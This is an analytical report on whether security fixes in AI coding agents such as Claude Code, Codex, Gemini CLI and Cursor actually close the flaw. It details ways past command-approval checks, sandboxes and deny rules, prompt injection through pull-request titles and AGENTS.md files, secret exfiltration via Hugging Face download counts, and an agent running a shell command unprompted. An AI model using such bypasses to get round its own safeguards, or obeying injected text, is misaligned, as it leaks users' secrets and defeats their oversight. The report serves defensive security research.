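CrewAI's CVE record has a different gap, because it links to the change that fixed the flaw but lists no fixed release. Third-party databases listed versions up to 1.10.2rc1, a test release, as affected, which implies that every later version is safe. But Garware's probe still escaped the target folder in the later version 1.11.0. Garware attributes the error to those databases, not the official record. Garware does not claim that 1.11.1 was the first safe release, having not tried some of the test releases in between.

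The LlamaIndex advisory concerned an image-encoding function that could read files outside the intended folder. It listed version 0.12.41 as fixed, but the function had not changed. Garware left the case out of the results as unresolved. Running the same probe and control on 0.12.41 and the previous release, 0.12.40, could at least show whether the behaviour had changed.

Much larger retests face the same problem. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for the JavaScript platform Node.js, found 94 advisories whose published trigger still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of these advisories may simply name the wrong version, so the researchers also tried the triggers on the newest release of each package. The trigger still worked in two packages, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000. The other cases were not necessarily all labelling errors,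 since some developers may have shipped a patch that failed and corrected it later. A newest release that blocks the trigger may also still have a sibling path.

### Other retests from 2026

Other researchers in 2026 replayed old triggers on current agents or attacked newly written patches. They used different designs from Garware's, so they mostly answered related but different questions.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) comes closest to the products that developers use. Li ran triggers from published advisories against current versions of eight coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI. Li sent each trigger to the agent's own approval check and, separately, to a real command shell in an isolated container. Li counted a violation only when the check allowed a command that then did something the policy forbade. Of 34 triggers, 33 had a forbidden effect in the container, and Li dropped the one that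 did not. Dropping it avoids a mistake similar to the one that the positive control prevents, because a check is not credited with stopping an input that would have done nothing anyway.

The agents' checks allowed between two and 21 of the 33 triggers (6.1% to 63.6%). Li pooled advisories from different products, so an agent was often tested on a trigger reported against a competitor. An agent that allowed such a trigger may never have had a fix for that flaw, so these figures are not rates of failed patches.

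The Codex results show how strongly settings affect a replay test. None of the 33 triggers made a lasting change to files inside Codex's read-only sandbox. Li then added rules that let Codex run common inspection commands without asking. Seven of the triggers matched those rules, and Codex runs matching commands outside the sandbox, even in read-only mode. A tester who tried the sandbox only without the rules would have reported no lasting changes, and that result would not have held for users who had added the rules.

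Li also built a replacement for these approval checks and reviewed it in three rounds, with full access to the source. In the first round, Li found 15 root causes of faults, eight of them security problems. In the second, on a revised version, Li found 18 more, six of them security problems. In the third, none of 21 working attacks succeeded with workspace writes disabled, but Li still found a way to alter a repository's metadata with them enabled. The counts do not apply to commercial agents because Li was reviewing a research prototype. But they show that someone who has the source and is looking for sibling paths can miss several in the first round.

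Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, studied 53 flaws in MCP servers, which give agents extra tools through a shared protocol. Of the 41 flaws with a repair, 37 were no longer exploitable and four still were. The developer of one server, which fetched web pages for the agent, tried to block access to private network addresses by filtering the addresses the server received. A user pointed out that the new filter came from another project and could be bypassed in the same ways. Shi and colleagues describe inspecting the repairs but give no test protocol, so it is unclear whether all 37 would withstand an attack by a second route.

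Some studies apply a second test to patches that AI systems wrote. In *PatchBench* (2026), Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 repair tasks on an existing benchmark of C and C++ programs. The researchers doubted that figure, partly because the benchmark used a single trigger per flaw and a patch might merely suppress the crash that the trigger caused. (They also suspected that the model remembered the developers' public patches.)

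*P2Patch* (2026) tested the first concern directly. After a patch blocked the original trigger, an attacking AI agent looked for another way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program. It found 68 bypasses across the runs. The paper reports a bypass rate of 41% as an upper bound on distinct bypasses, because some may use the same path with a differently encoded input. Garware draws the same distinction between input variants and sibling paths, and the experiment had no automated check for it.

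*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an AI-written patch that failed when tested by a second route. The patch removed hostile web code from messages in the part of the program that normally converts them, and it stopped three attack variants. The attack still worked when a message arrived already wrapped, because that message left the function earlier, by a route the patch had not changed. All these patches were machine-generated in experiments, so the studies do not show how often vendors' own fixes fail. They do show that testing a second route changes the verdict outside agent frameworks as well.

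### Why the method is hard to use on closed products

Garware's method is hard to apply to closed coding agents because testers need the source code to choose the sibling path. In PraisonAI, the fix showed which files the developers had guarded, and reading the rest of the code could reveal the one they had missed. Outside observers of Claude Code or Cursor can't compare the fix with the rest of the code in this way.

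The observer can still make informed guesses. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Of these, 77 concerned the part that decides which commands may run. The paper traces this concentration to one assumption, that a command's text is enough to tell what it will do. A tester could look for signs of the same assumption in a closed agent and design harmless probes based on it.

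A violation found this way would be as conclusive as one found in open code. Finding no violation would be much harder to interpret, because the patch may cover the second path, the path may not exist in this product, or the probe may never have reached it. A positive control rules out the last possibility only if the authorised action goes through the same code as the probe, and the tester can rarely be sure of that without the source.

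Retesting is also harder when the tester has to get the model to request the forbidden action. Garware could avoid this by calling the frameworks' functions directly, but a closed agent may not allow that. In Li's live trials with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, one of two models tested, 12 of 46 trials produced no forbidden effect. In nine of the 12, the model never issued a command, so a tester who looked only at the outcomes would have credited the harness with nine refusals that came from the model. In two more, the model put the command inside another one, which led the agent to ask for approval. In the remaining trial, the agent's own rule blocked the command as written.

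Terms of use can also limit testing. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated benchmarking, so the results omit products for which outsiders already have the least evidence.

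## Case reports of one boundary that was fixed several times

Outsiders who can't find another way to bypass a boundary by reading the source code can wait for someone else to find one. If the vendor then has to fix the same boundary again, the new advisory is in effect a test of the earlier fixes. Command approval in Claude Code has a public record of such repeated fixes from August 2025 to the summer of 2026.

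### Parsing errors in 2025

The rule for command approval is that Claude Code must ask the user before running a command unless the command is harmless or the user has already allowed it. To follow this rule, the harness has to predict from the command's text what the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, will do.

The earliest of these fixes by version number is in 1.0.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic had assumed that the agent could safely run any command on the list without asking the user, but the listed commands let it read a file and send its contents over the network.

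The next flaw was that the harness and the shell could interpret the same command differently, which trimming the list could not fix. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), an error in command parsing let attackers bypass the confirmation prompt in versions below 1.0.20. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), a copy of the advisory, identifies the command as echo, which normally just prints text, and credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate.

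GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes another bypass, reported by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, that used the search program rg. The advisory again attributes the flaw to "an error in command parsing". The two notices are too short to show how closely the flaws were related. The attacks were input variants if one faulty parser handled both commands, and sibling paths if each command had its own rule. In the second case, even a perfect repair of one rule would not have fixed the other.

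Publication dates also don't reliably show the order of the fixes. The flaw that Anthropic fixed in 1.0.4 became public on 16 August 2025, twelve days after the one it fixed later, in 1.0.20.

### From forbidden arguments to allowed ones

The fix for CVE-2025-66032 went further, according to RyotaK, the engineer at the security company GMO Flatt Security who reported the flaw. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) writes that Claude Code ran a command without his approval although he had not turned approval off. He then found eight ways to make it run arbitrary commands without approval.

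At the time, Claude Code used two lists to decide which commands it could run without asking. The first named commands that normally only read data. The second was a blocklist of patterns in the arguments (the words that follow a command) that would make those commands dangerous. Claude Code therefore allowed any dangerous argument that its developers had not thought to block.

Three of the eight bypasses used a dangerous option that the blocklist had missed. A fourth used a shortened form of a listed option's name, which the program also accepted. A fifth used a feature of the command's own small editing language that the check did not look for. Two more worked because the harness divided the command into arguments differently from the shell or program. The last did not depend on any particular command, because the harness did not detect one of the ways the shell builds new text from variables.

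RyotaK writes that Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist in version 1.0.93. An allowlist rejects any option that isn't on it, including those nobody thought about, so it blocks the first three bypasses and many others like them. It is less clear whether it blocks the last three. The harness still has to split the line into a command, its options and their values before checking them against the list, and if it splits the line differently from the shell, it may approve something other than what runs.

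The evidence for the redesign is RyotaK's article. The advisory, as reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), mentions parsing errors related to a shell variable and to short option flags, and tells users to update. It does not mention eight bypasses or a change of approach. Someone who read only the advisory would reasonably have taken the fix for another parsing repair like those Anthropic had already made. RyotaK was well placed to know what changed and had no obvious reason to flatter the vendor, but he does not describe testing the new design or claim that it is complete.

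### Another bypass after the redesign

On 3 February 2026 Anthropic disclosed another approval bypass, through the file-searching command `find`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) again gives the cause as a command parsing error. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists the severity as 7.7 out of 10 and the fixed version as 2.0.72, well after the redesign in 1.0.93.

The redesign may have been incomplete, but Intruder's record is not enough to tell, because it lists the affected versions as everything "prior to version 2.0.72", with no starting point. The flaw could have been present in 1.0.93, in which case the allowlist had missed a route, or it could have arrived in a later release as a new mistake at the same boundary. Someone with a copy of 1.0.93 could find out by running the trigger on it. In either case, the CVE shows that later versions had a flaw at the approval boundary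 despite the move to an allowlist.

Other advisories from the same period concern related restrictions. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* lists one in which a command joined to others bypassed restrictions on writing files, and another in which changing folders did so. In a third, which Anthropic rated low severity, a symbolic link bypassed a rule that denied access, much like the linked folder in the example of the two patches. These advisories belong to the same series if the class is "the harness misjudges what a line of text will do", but not if it is "commands that run without approval".

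The published CVEs are also only a small part of what researchers reported, so they badly understate how often this boundary failed. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (June 2026) put his own total at around 50 separate vulnerabilities that bypass the permission system and run arbitrary commands, far more than the handful of CVEs above. He does not say how many Anthropic had fixed, how many shared a cause or how many got round an earlier fix.

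### Approval when nobody is there to ask

The same article is mainly about Claude Code's GitHub Action, a package that runs the agent automatically on a build server in response to events in a code repository. No user is present to approve commands, and the server holds passwords and access tokens, which the documentation calls secrets. The security requirement here is that text written by a stranger must not make the workflow reveal those secrets.

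By default, the Action was supposed to run only for people with permission to change the repository. It made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts, on the assumption that an administrator had installed them. But anyone can create an App, and an App can open an issue in a public repository without being installed there. One of the Action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the other did not. RyotaK reported the missing check on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic added it to the second mode within four days.

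On 17 January he reported a weakness in Anthropic's example workflow, which let any GitHub user start the agent. The agent posted a summary of its work on a public page, and a stranger could trick it into including a secret. Anthropic turned the summary off by default. An attacker could still get secrets out through a command for reading issues, because it accepts web addresses as well as issue numbers. Anthropic wrapped the command in a script that accepts only a number. An attacker could also edit an issue after a trusted user had opened it, so Anthropic made the Action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started.

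In his timeline, RyotaK describes February to April as "several rounds of remediation and follow-up bypasses". He lists the fixed version as 1.0.94 of the Action, which is numbered separately from Claude Code and is unrelated to Claude Code 1.0.93. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflow of Cline, another coding agent.

One of Anthropic's later measures removed secrets from the environment of any process that Claude Code launched. The environment is the set of named values a program receives when it starts. Microsoft (2026) then reported that the Action could still expose workflow secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the agent's file-reading tool lacked the shell tool's isolation and could reach an environment that still contained the secrets. Anthropic fixed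 this in Claude Code 2.1.128. If the blog, a minor source, is right about the mechanism, this was another sibling path, because Anthropic had protected the shell but not the file reader. The order of the two changes is also uncertain.

Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University attacked a different Anthropic workflow, Claude Code Security Review, which inspects proposed code changes. They called the attack "Comment and Control". Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how it worked on three products. Anthropic's tool put the title of a pull request directly into the model's instructions, on the assumption that a title is only a label. The agent followed a malicious title and published the workflow's keys as if they were review findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its key in a public comment.

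GitHub's Copilot agent filtered secrets out of the environment of the commands it ran, scanned its output for secrets and restricted network access. Guan bypassed all three defences. The filtered secrets were still in the parent process, the scanner did not detect them once the agent had encoded them, and the firewall let the agent send them out by pushing code to GitHub. GitHub at first called this a "previously identified architectural limitation", but later reopened the report and paid $500.

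All three vendors paid for Guan's findings, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic had rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 for it. Without a CVE, this episode will be missing from any history of these workflows based on the CVE catalogue.

### Meged's three rounds

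Elad Meged's work at Novee Security overlaps with this period and concerns the same kind of workflow. Reports of it give different counts. Help Net Security mentions "multiple findings", and Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic issued "multiple patches" before assigning CVE-2026-54316. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) counts three flaws in Claude Code, one with a CVE. That agrees with Meged's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, where he described three rounds of report and fix over about three months.

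| Round | Assumption that failed | What Anthropic changed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command is harmless if its text contains no suspicious shell syntax | Took most shell commands away from the workflow | Reading files with commands that Claude Code approves by itself |
| 2 | The workspace limit covers every command on the read-only list | Closed the public channel that carried the secrets out | Reading files outside the workspace |
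| 3 | Every page on an approved website is safe to fetch | Ended the blanket approval of one website | Unknown for the other approved websites |

In the first round, Anthropic's pipeline ran 23 checks on a command before approving it, and Meged's command passed them all. The command looked ordinary, but Git interpreted one argument as the name of a program to run. This resembles the bypasses in RyotaK's first article, but Anthropic's response was more drastic: it removed the workflow's access to most of the shell instead of adding another check.

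The second round depended on two lists that did not match. Claude Code approved more than 40 read-only commands automatically, while a shorter list decided which of them had to stay inside the workspace. A command on the first list but not the second could read any file on the server. When Meged reported this, Anthropic replied that it fell outside the current threat model and that the limit was never meant as a security barrier, though a way to steal data would be interesting. Meged then showed that the agent could read the workflow's secrets and publish them in its own summary, and Anthropic closed the summary. (RyotaK's January report also led Anthropic to switch off a public summary, and one change may have answered both.)

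Anthropic and Meged were applying different rules. The second fix was complete if the rule was "secrets do not leave through the summary", but Anthropic had fixed nothing if the rule was "the agent reads only inside the workspace", which it had never promised. The agent could still read outside the workspace, and in the third round Meged found another way to get data out.

Claude Code's web-fetching tool did not ask permission to fetch pages from about 98 approved sites, mostly sources of programming documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-54316, which thanks Novee, an attacker could use those counts as a covert channel for files, environment variables or command output. Meged told Help Net Security that this channel needed "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no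 logs".

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. Unlike the record for the find flaw, it includes a starting version, which predates every fix described so far. The hole was therefore open while Anthropic repaired its command parser, changed its argument lists and closed the workflow's summary. None of those fixes caused it, and most had nothing to do with fetching web pages. But they show that an outsider can learn little about one check from a series of sound repairs to the check beside it.

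The CVE also covers less than some summaries suggest. Its title and description concern the approval of one website, and its severity score of 6.0 reflects only a loss of confidentiality. It doesn't include the code execution from the first round or the file reading from the second. The description also doesn't mention the other approved sites, so users can't tell from it whether Anthropic checked them for places where strangers can publish and watch a counter.

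### What the patches told the researcher, and what the bounties told the vendor

Meged's claim that each patch showed him where to look next fits the three rounds reasonably well. Once the workflow lost shell access, file reading was the obvious thing left to try, and once the summary was closed off, he had to find another way to get the data out. RyotaK also reports repeated fixes and bypasses in the same product, which makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to Meged's method.

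The fixes probably made attacks harder to carry out and removed the worst outcome, but also made the remaining attacks harder for a defender to notice. The attack in round one ran commands directly, whereas the attack in round three needed an unusual channel and considerable patience. Meged said that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that the attacks became harder to detect each round.

He objects to paying for each bug separately because it lets a vendor go on treating the bugs as isolated. He calls the result a "perverse signal", because each payment implies that the vendor considers the matter closed. He was careful not to accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and thought it had treated him well.

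Meged's argument has some merit, but the bounty is probably not the main cause. Anthropic's bounty policy describes a project to fix command-approval bypasses together, so paying per bug did not stop the company from seeing a common cause. Anthropic also paid RyotaK $3,800 for his GitHub Action reports and a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses he found afterwards, so it rewarded him for showing that a fix was incomplete. RyotaK complains instead that the rewards for this kind of research are too small given the damage an attack could do. A vendor that paid no bounties would still have to decide whether to repair one route or redesign the boundary. Meged's argument so far rests on his experience with one vendor, and testing it properly would require comparing fixes under different payment schemes.

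Anthropic has said little in public about the criticism. Help Net Security's article includes no reply from the company. SecurityBrief US quotes Anthropic's analysis that the exposure put at risk "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". In that quote, Anthropic acknowledges the impact but does not say whether it agrees that the three findings had one cause.

### How Google and OpenAI responded to the same researcher

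Meged also attacked Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes all the findings as one class. That is true only if the class is as broad as "one part of the harness trusts a decision that another part made".

In Google's case, two assumptions failed. The workflow started the agent in a separate process without the secrets, to keep the agent from reading them, but they were still readable in the parent process. Google also relied on a list of permitted commands, but the harness checked the list only when it set up its tools, not when a command ran. The attack worked with the settings that Google's documentation recommended for untrusted input. According to Mynavi News, it could have let an attacker take over Gemini CLI's main repository.

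Google rated the flaw 10.0 and changed the trust model for runs with no user present. Underhill calls this a breaking change, meaning that some existing setups would stop working until their owners adjusted them. Vendors dislike making such changes, which suggests that Google thought a narrower fix would not be enough. Meged praised the heading "Update to the Trust Model" in Google's advisory because it "names the problem structurally".

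A structural fix still needs testing, as Claude Code's move to an allowlist shows. Google had an advantage here because Gemini CLI is open source. Outsiders could read how the new trust decision worked and look for code that did not use it, whereas for most of Anthropic's changes they depended on what Meged and RyotaK chose to write.

The Codex flaw was in a workflow with two stages that shared a folder. The first stage read untrusted text and had almost no permissions, while the second had a GitHub token. OpenAI checked the first stage's answer before starting the second, but the first stage could also write to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that Codex loads whenever it starts. The second stage then loaded the attacker's text as instructions. OpenAI had assumed that validating the answer was enough, and its sandbox's list of protected files did not include AGENTS.md.

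OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs with separate copies of the folder, so that nothing the first stage writes can reach the second. This thoroughly repairs OpenAI's own workflow, but a change to a workflow file protects only the people who use that file. Underhill's comparison lists no CVE for the repair. Underhill reports that OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, and that the researchers warned of continuing risk for organisations with similar multi-stage workflows. Meged said in his talk that OpenAI had also added AGENTS.md to the protected list. If that change is in the product and not only in OpenAI's repository, it would help other users too, although it still only adds one more name to a list.

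The three vendors' fixes differed in scope. Google changed how its product determines what to trust, OpenAI rebuilt its own workflow, and Anthropic made three successive changes to what its agent could run, publish and fetch. Google's fix seems the most likely to cover more than the reported trigger, partly because users had to give something up for it. But nobody has published follow-up tests of it like those Meged ran on Anthropic's fixes, so the comparison is uneven.

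### Configuration files in Cursor

Cursor's history with configuration files is shorter, and the evidence that one fix left the next flaw open is weaker. The invariant is that the agent cannot make the editor run a program just by changing a file. In *The Hacker News*' "Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft" (2025), the security researcher Ari Marzouk says products break it because their makers treat the editor's old features as harmless, since "they've been there for years". An editor that runs whatever program is named in its settings was safe enough while only the user edited those settings. Once an agent that reads strangers' text can edit them, a stranger can choose the program.

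CVE-2025-54130 covers an attack in which Cursor's agent changed the editor's settings file. In CVE-2025-61590, the agent instead changed a workspace configuration file, which can override those settings. Both attacks depended on the agent being able to write files without asking. Since changing either file could produce the same result, protecting only the settings file would not have prevented the second attack.

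The workspace flaw has the higher CVE number, which suggests that it was catalogued later, but the number does not show when the flaw appeared or whether an attacker could use it after the first fix. To call the first fix incomplete, an outsider would need to run the second attack on the version that contained that fix. Anthropic responded to the settings-file attack on Claude Code with a security warning, so there was no code change that anyone could test for completeness.

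### The fixes that left no trace

A series of advisories like Claude Code's is good evidence that earlier fixes didn't cover the whole class of vulnerability, as long as the class is stated. One later violation of the same invariant, in a version that already had the fix, is enough to show this. The series is much weaker evidence of how well a vendor fixes vulnerabilities in general, because a complete fix produces no further advisories.

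An outsider cannot calculate how often a vendor's fixes fail without the number of fixes or a list of which reports bypassed earlier ones. Five follow-up advisories could mean that researchers bypassed five of six fixes, or five of sixty. RyotaK's 50 or so reports could fit either case. Anthropic may have fixed most of them permanently, which would make the published bypasses exceptions. Or many of the reports may have been bypasses of earlier fixes, which would mean the boundary was weak for a long time.

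The number of reported flaws also depends on how closely researchers examine a product. Claude Code is popular, has a bounty program and attracted at least two researchers who tested the same boundary repeatedly over months. A product with the same flaws but no such researchers would have fewer reports. For the same reason, an absence of new reports after CVE-2026-54316 would not show that the latest fix was complete unless people were known to be looking for flaws.

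The boundary also changed in mid-August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes Johann Rehberger's attack on a session in auto mode. When the page-fetching tool failed on his website, the agent used a shell command without being told to, and it ran his code in up to 80% of his attempts.

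## Case reports of fixes released without notice

Repeated advisories can show that an earlier fix was incomplete, but only if the vendor publishes them. Outsiders usually learn of a silent fix by luck, for instance when a researcher reports a flaw that the vendor has already repaired. Aonan Guan of Wyze Labs reported one such flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, which limits the computers that the agent's commands can reach. Guan had also attacked the GitHub workflows of Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

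### An empty list that allowed everything

Users list the domains that sandboxed commands may contact, and a proxy checks outgoing connections against the list. A sandboxed command should never reach a host the user has not approved.

A user who wants no network access leaves the list of allowed domains empty, which is the strictest setting. The sandbox's open-source library, sandbox-runtime, treated an empty list as no restriction. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the library did not properly enforce the sandbox if the policy named no allowed domains.

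Anthropic fixed the library in version 0.0.16. It released the update that fixed Claude Code on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The fix was small but structural, because the code no longer used the number of approved domains to decide whether to restrict the network.

Accounts differ on who found the flaw. The advisory thanks the GitHub user bendrucker, but Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, credits Guan with finding and reporting both sandbox flaws. Guan says he found this one independently, so both accounts may be right.

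This first fix was partly disclosed. The flaw has an advisory and a number, CVE-2025-66479, but both name the library. Lyons reports that Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code as well, and that Anthropic refused, saying, "The root cause is in the library." Assigning the number to the faulty component is reasonable, but Guan says most Claude Code users have never heard of the library. He also says the release note for the fixed version of Claude Code described a change to how the proxy looks up addresses and did not mention security.

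### A hostname that two layers read differently

The second flaw affected users who had approved a domain and all its subdomains. The filter allowed any hostname whose ending matched an approved domain. The operating system, which made the connection, could stop reading the hostname before the end and connect to a different host.

An attacker would first have needed to run code inside the sandbox, for instance through prompt injection. That code could then have sent out cloud credentials, GitHub tokens or source code.

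Guan dates both flaws to 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. If he is right, the first was open for 37 days, and the November update that fixed it left the second in place for another four months. That update gave users with an empty list of approved domains the protection they had asked for, but it did not do so for users who had approved a whole family of domains.

A replay test of the first flaw would have missed the second. The tester would have left the list empty, tried to connect and seen the sandbox refuse. Even the hostname trick would have failed with an empty list, because it works only when the list contains an approved ending for the hostile name to match.

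### One class or two

The first flaw came from treating an empty list as the absence of a rule, and the second from assuming that two programs would parse a hostname the same way. An engineer could have found and fixed every misread empty setting without looking at the hostname filter. The second flaw's cause is closer to that of Claude Code's command-approval flaws, where the harness and the shell interpreted the same line differently.

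The two flaws had different root causes, so if flaws are classed by root cause, the November fix may have been complete for the first class. But both flaws broke the same guarantee, and the fix was incomplete if judged by whether it secured that guarantee. A user who cares whether private keys can leave the machine will probably prefer to judge the fix by the guarantee.

It would be harsh to fault Anthropic's engineers for missing the second flaw while fixing the first. Guan was reading the library's source in November but did not report the hostname flaw until April. He may not have been looking for it all that time, but the delay suggests that it was not obvious. The first flaw did give Anthropic a reason to review the whole network boundary, and the company may have found the second through such a review, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

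### Which release contained the fix

Guan dates the second fix to Claude Code 2.1.90. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it found and fixed the flaw before hearing from him. It said it put the fix in a public commit (a recorded change to the library's code) on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan filed his report on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding.

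Version 2.1.88, the release that exposed Claude Code's source code, is hard to check. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic promptly removed it from npm, the registry that distributes the package. Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* says that Anthropic's changelog listed the release at the time, dated 30 March. The copy of Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) that runs to 18 April has no entry for it between 2.1.87 on 29 March and 2.1.89 on 1 April.

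The withdrawal may explain the disagreement. The fix may have first shipped in 2.1.88, and Guan may have named a later version because people could still install it. That would not explain why he chose 2.1.90 over 2.1.89, and the press reports give no test results for either. Someone with copies of all four releases could settle the question by running the reported trigger on each, with an ordinary approved connection as a control. Until then, 2.1.90 is the safer minimum because it includes the fix according to both accounts.

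The difference changes the period of exposure by only a day or two. Guan told Lyons that he does not dispute Anthropic's timeline and that it "is not the core issue". He objects that Anthropic fixed a boundary users had configured themselves without telling them it had been broken.

The public commit is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, but it does not show how or when Anthropic first learned of the flaw.

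### What the public commit let outsiders check

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lyons that "Anyone can view" the commit. Outsiders can therefore compare the old filter with the new one, see whether the change blocks only one odd spelling or alters how the filter interprets names, and write tests for other spellings.

However, few Claude Code users are likely to follow the library's history, and those who do would have to recognize that this commit matters among the routine changes. The commit alone doesn't establish which release of Claude Code included the fix, as the version dispute shows. Outsiders also can't learn from it whether Anthropic looked for other names that the filter and the operating system would interpret differently, or whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

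Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 do not mention the hostname fix. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, a copy of the notes made within hours of the release, doesn't mention it either, so Anthropic did not delete a line about it from 2.1.90's notes later.

On 20 May, seven weeks after the fix, Guan said there was still no advisory, CVE or changelog note. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, issued a public warning the next day. *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) told users to update and limit the agent's access to sensitive data. Its only listed source was SecurityWeek's article, so the warning depended on Guan having gone public.

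### Deny rules and very long commands

In the same week, a flaw came to light in another Claude Code boundary, its deny rules, and it is even less certain which version fixed it. A deny rule names something the agent must never do. In its documentation, Anthropic says that deny rules prevent Claude Code from using the specified tool and that Claude Code evaluates them before the other kinds of rule.

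Claude Code checks each part of a command line that chains several commands together, but after its source code leaked, the security company Adversa AI found an exception. If there were more than 50 parts, Claude Code stopped checking them and asked the user for permission instead. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* traces the limit to an internal ticket about long commands freezing the interface. A comment in the code justified the limit on the grounds that legitimate commands do not have so many parts and that asking is a safe default. But an attacker's instructions can lead the model to write such a command, and asking is not a safe default when the user has already said no.

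Adversa AI set a deny rule against one program and tested it twice. Claude Code blocked the program on its own, but showed an approval prompt when the program was part of a chain of commands just over the checking limit. Adversa AI says the rule was "silently bypassed", which is only partly fair. The user could see from the prompt that the command had too many parts to check, and could still refuse it, but the prompt didn't mention that a deny rule applied. Adversa AI also claims that automated runs would approve the command automatically, but its published test of the long chain shows Claude Code prompting for approval first.

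On 4 April, Adversa AI added that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, citing the phrase "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation" in the release notes. But Anthropic lists that phrase among fixes to the tool for PowerShell, a shell used mainly on Windows, while Adversa AI's flaw was in the checks for Bash, a different shell. The phrase also refers to a parser failing, whereas Adversa AI described a limit on the number of parts in a command.

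The note therefore describes a related flaw in another tool. Anthropic may also have fixed the Bash checks in 2.1.90 without saying so, but the note is not evidence of that, and Adversa AI reports no retest. Running Adversa AI's two tests on 2.1.89, 2.1.90 and a few later versions would show when the behaviour changed.

Anthropic did announce other repairs to deny rules over the following weeks.

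| Version | Date in 2026 | What could go wrong before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.98 | 9 April | For some piped commands that also changed folder, Claude Code asked the user instead of refusing |
| 2.1.101 | 10 April | A hook, meaning a script that runs before an action, could turn a refusal into a question |
| 2.1.110 | 15 April | A hook could change a request, and Claude Code did not check the new version against the deny rules |
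| 2.1.113 | 17 April | A deny rule did not recognise a forbidden command when certain other programs launched it |

If a deny rule is meant to always prevent the action, these are four more ways it can fail, and each was either still open in 2.1.90 or introduced soon afterwards. Even if that release did fix the long-command flaw, it probably did not make deny rules reliable. In July, Classmethod (2026) listed many further fixes to permission checks in version 2.1.214.

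Like the flaw Adversa AI found, two of the April flaws replaced a refusal with a permission prompt. On 6 November, Anthropic added an optional setting that denies any action that would otherwise require a prompt. Adversa AI had suggested in April doing this only for commands over the limit. With the new setting on, a weakened deny rule should no longer lead to a prompt, whatever weakened it. But the setting also refuses ordinary actions the user might have approved, which is presumably why it is optional.

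### Whether a stronger check already existed

Adversa AI makes a more serious accusation, that Anthropic had already written a better check but left it out of the public builds. It says the leaked code contains a newer parser that applies deny rules before giving up on a complex command, while the public builds used an older parser that did not apply them first.

Adversa AI names the file, lines and function involved, so anyone with a copy of the leaked code could check the claim. The claim is also plausible, since companies often keep a replacement in the code for some time before switching it on. But the evidence is one security company's reading of code that Anthropic did not mean to publish. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* is a news summary that repeats the finding about the limit without independently checking it.

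Even if the parser existed, the code would not show why Anthropic had not enabled it. The parser might have been slower or had faults. Adversa AI's account of the motive is less convincing than its account of what the code did. It blames the cost of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but the ticket it cites concerns a frozen interface, and Adversa AI itself describes checking deny rules as text matching that takes little computation.

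The episode shows that a vendor can know more about a weakness than it discloses in its release notes. Outsiders could have discovered the limit by testing long commands, but they could not have learned about the unused parser without the leak.

### The case for keeping quiet

In press coverage of the hostname flaw, Anthropic points out that the fix came before Guan's report and that the commit was public, but it does not explain why it gave users no notice. The reasonable arguments a vendor could make for not notifying users fit this case poorly.

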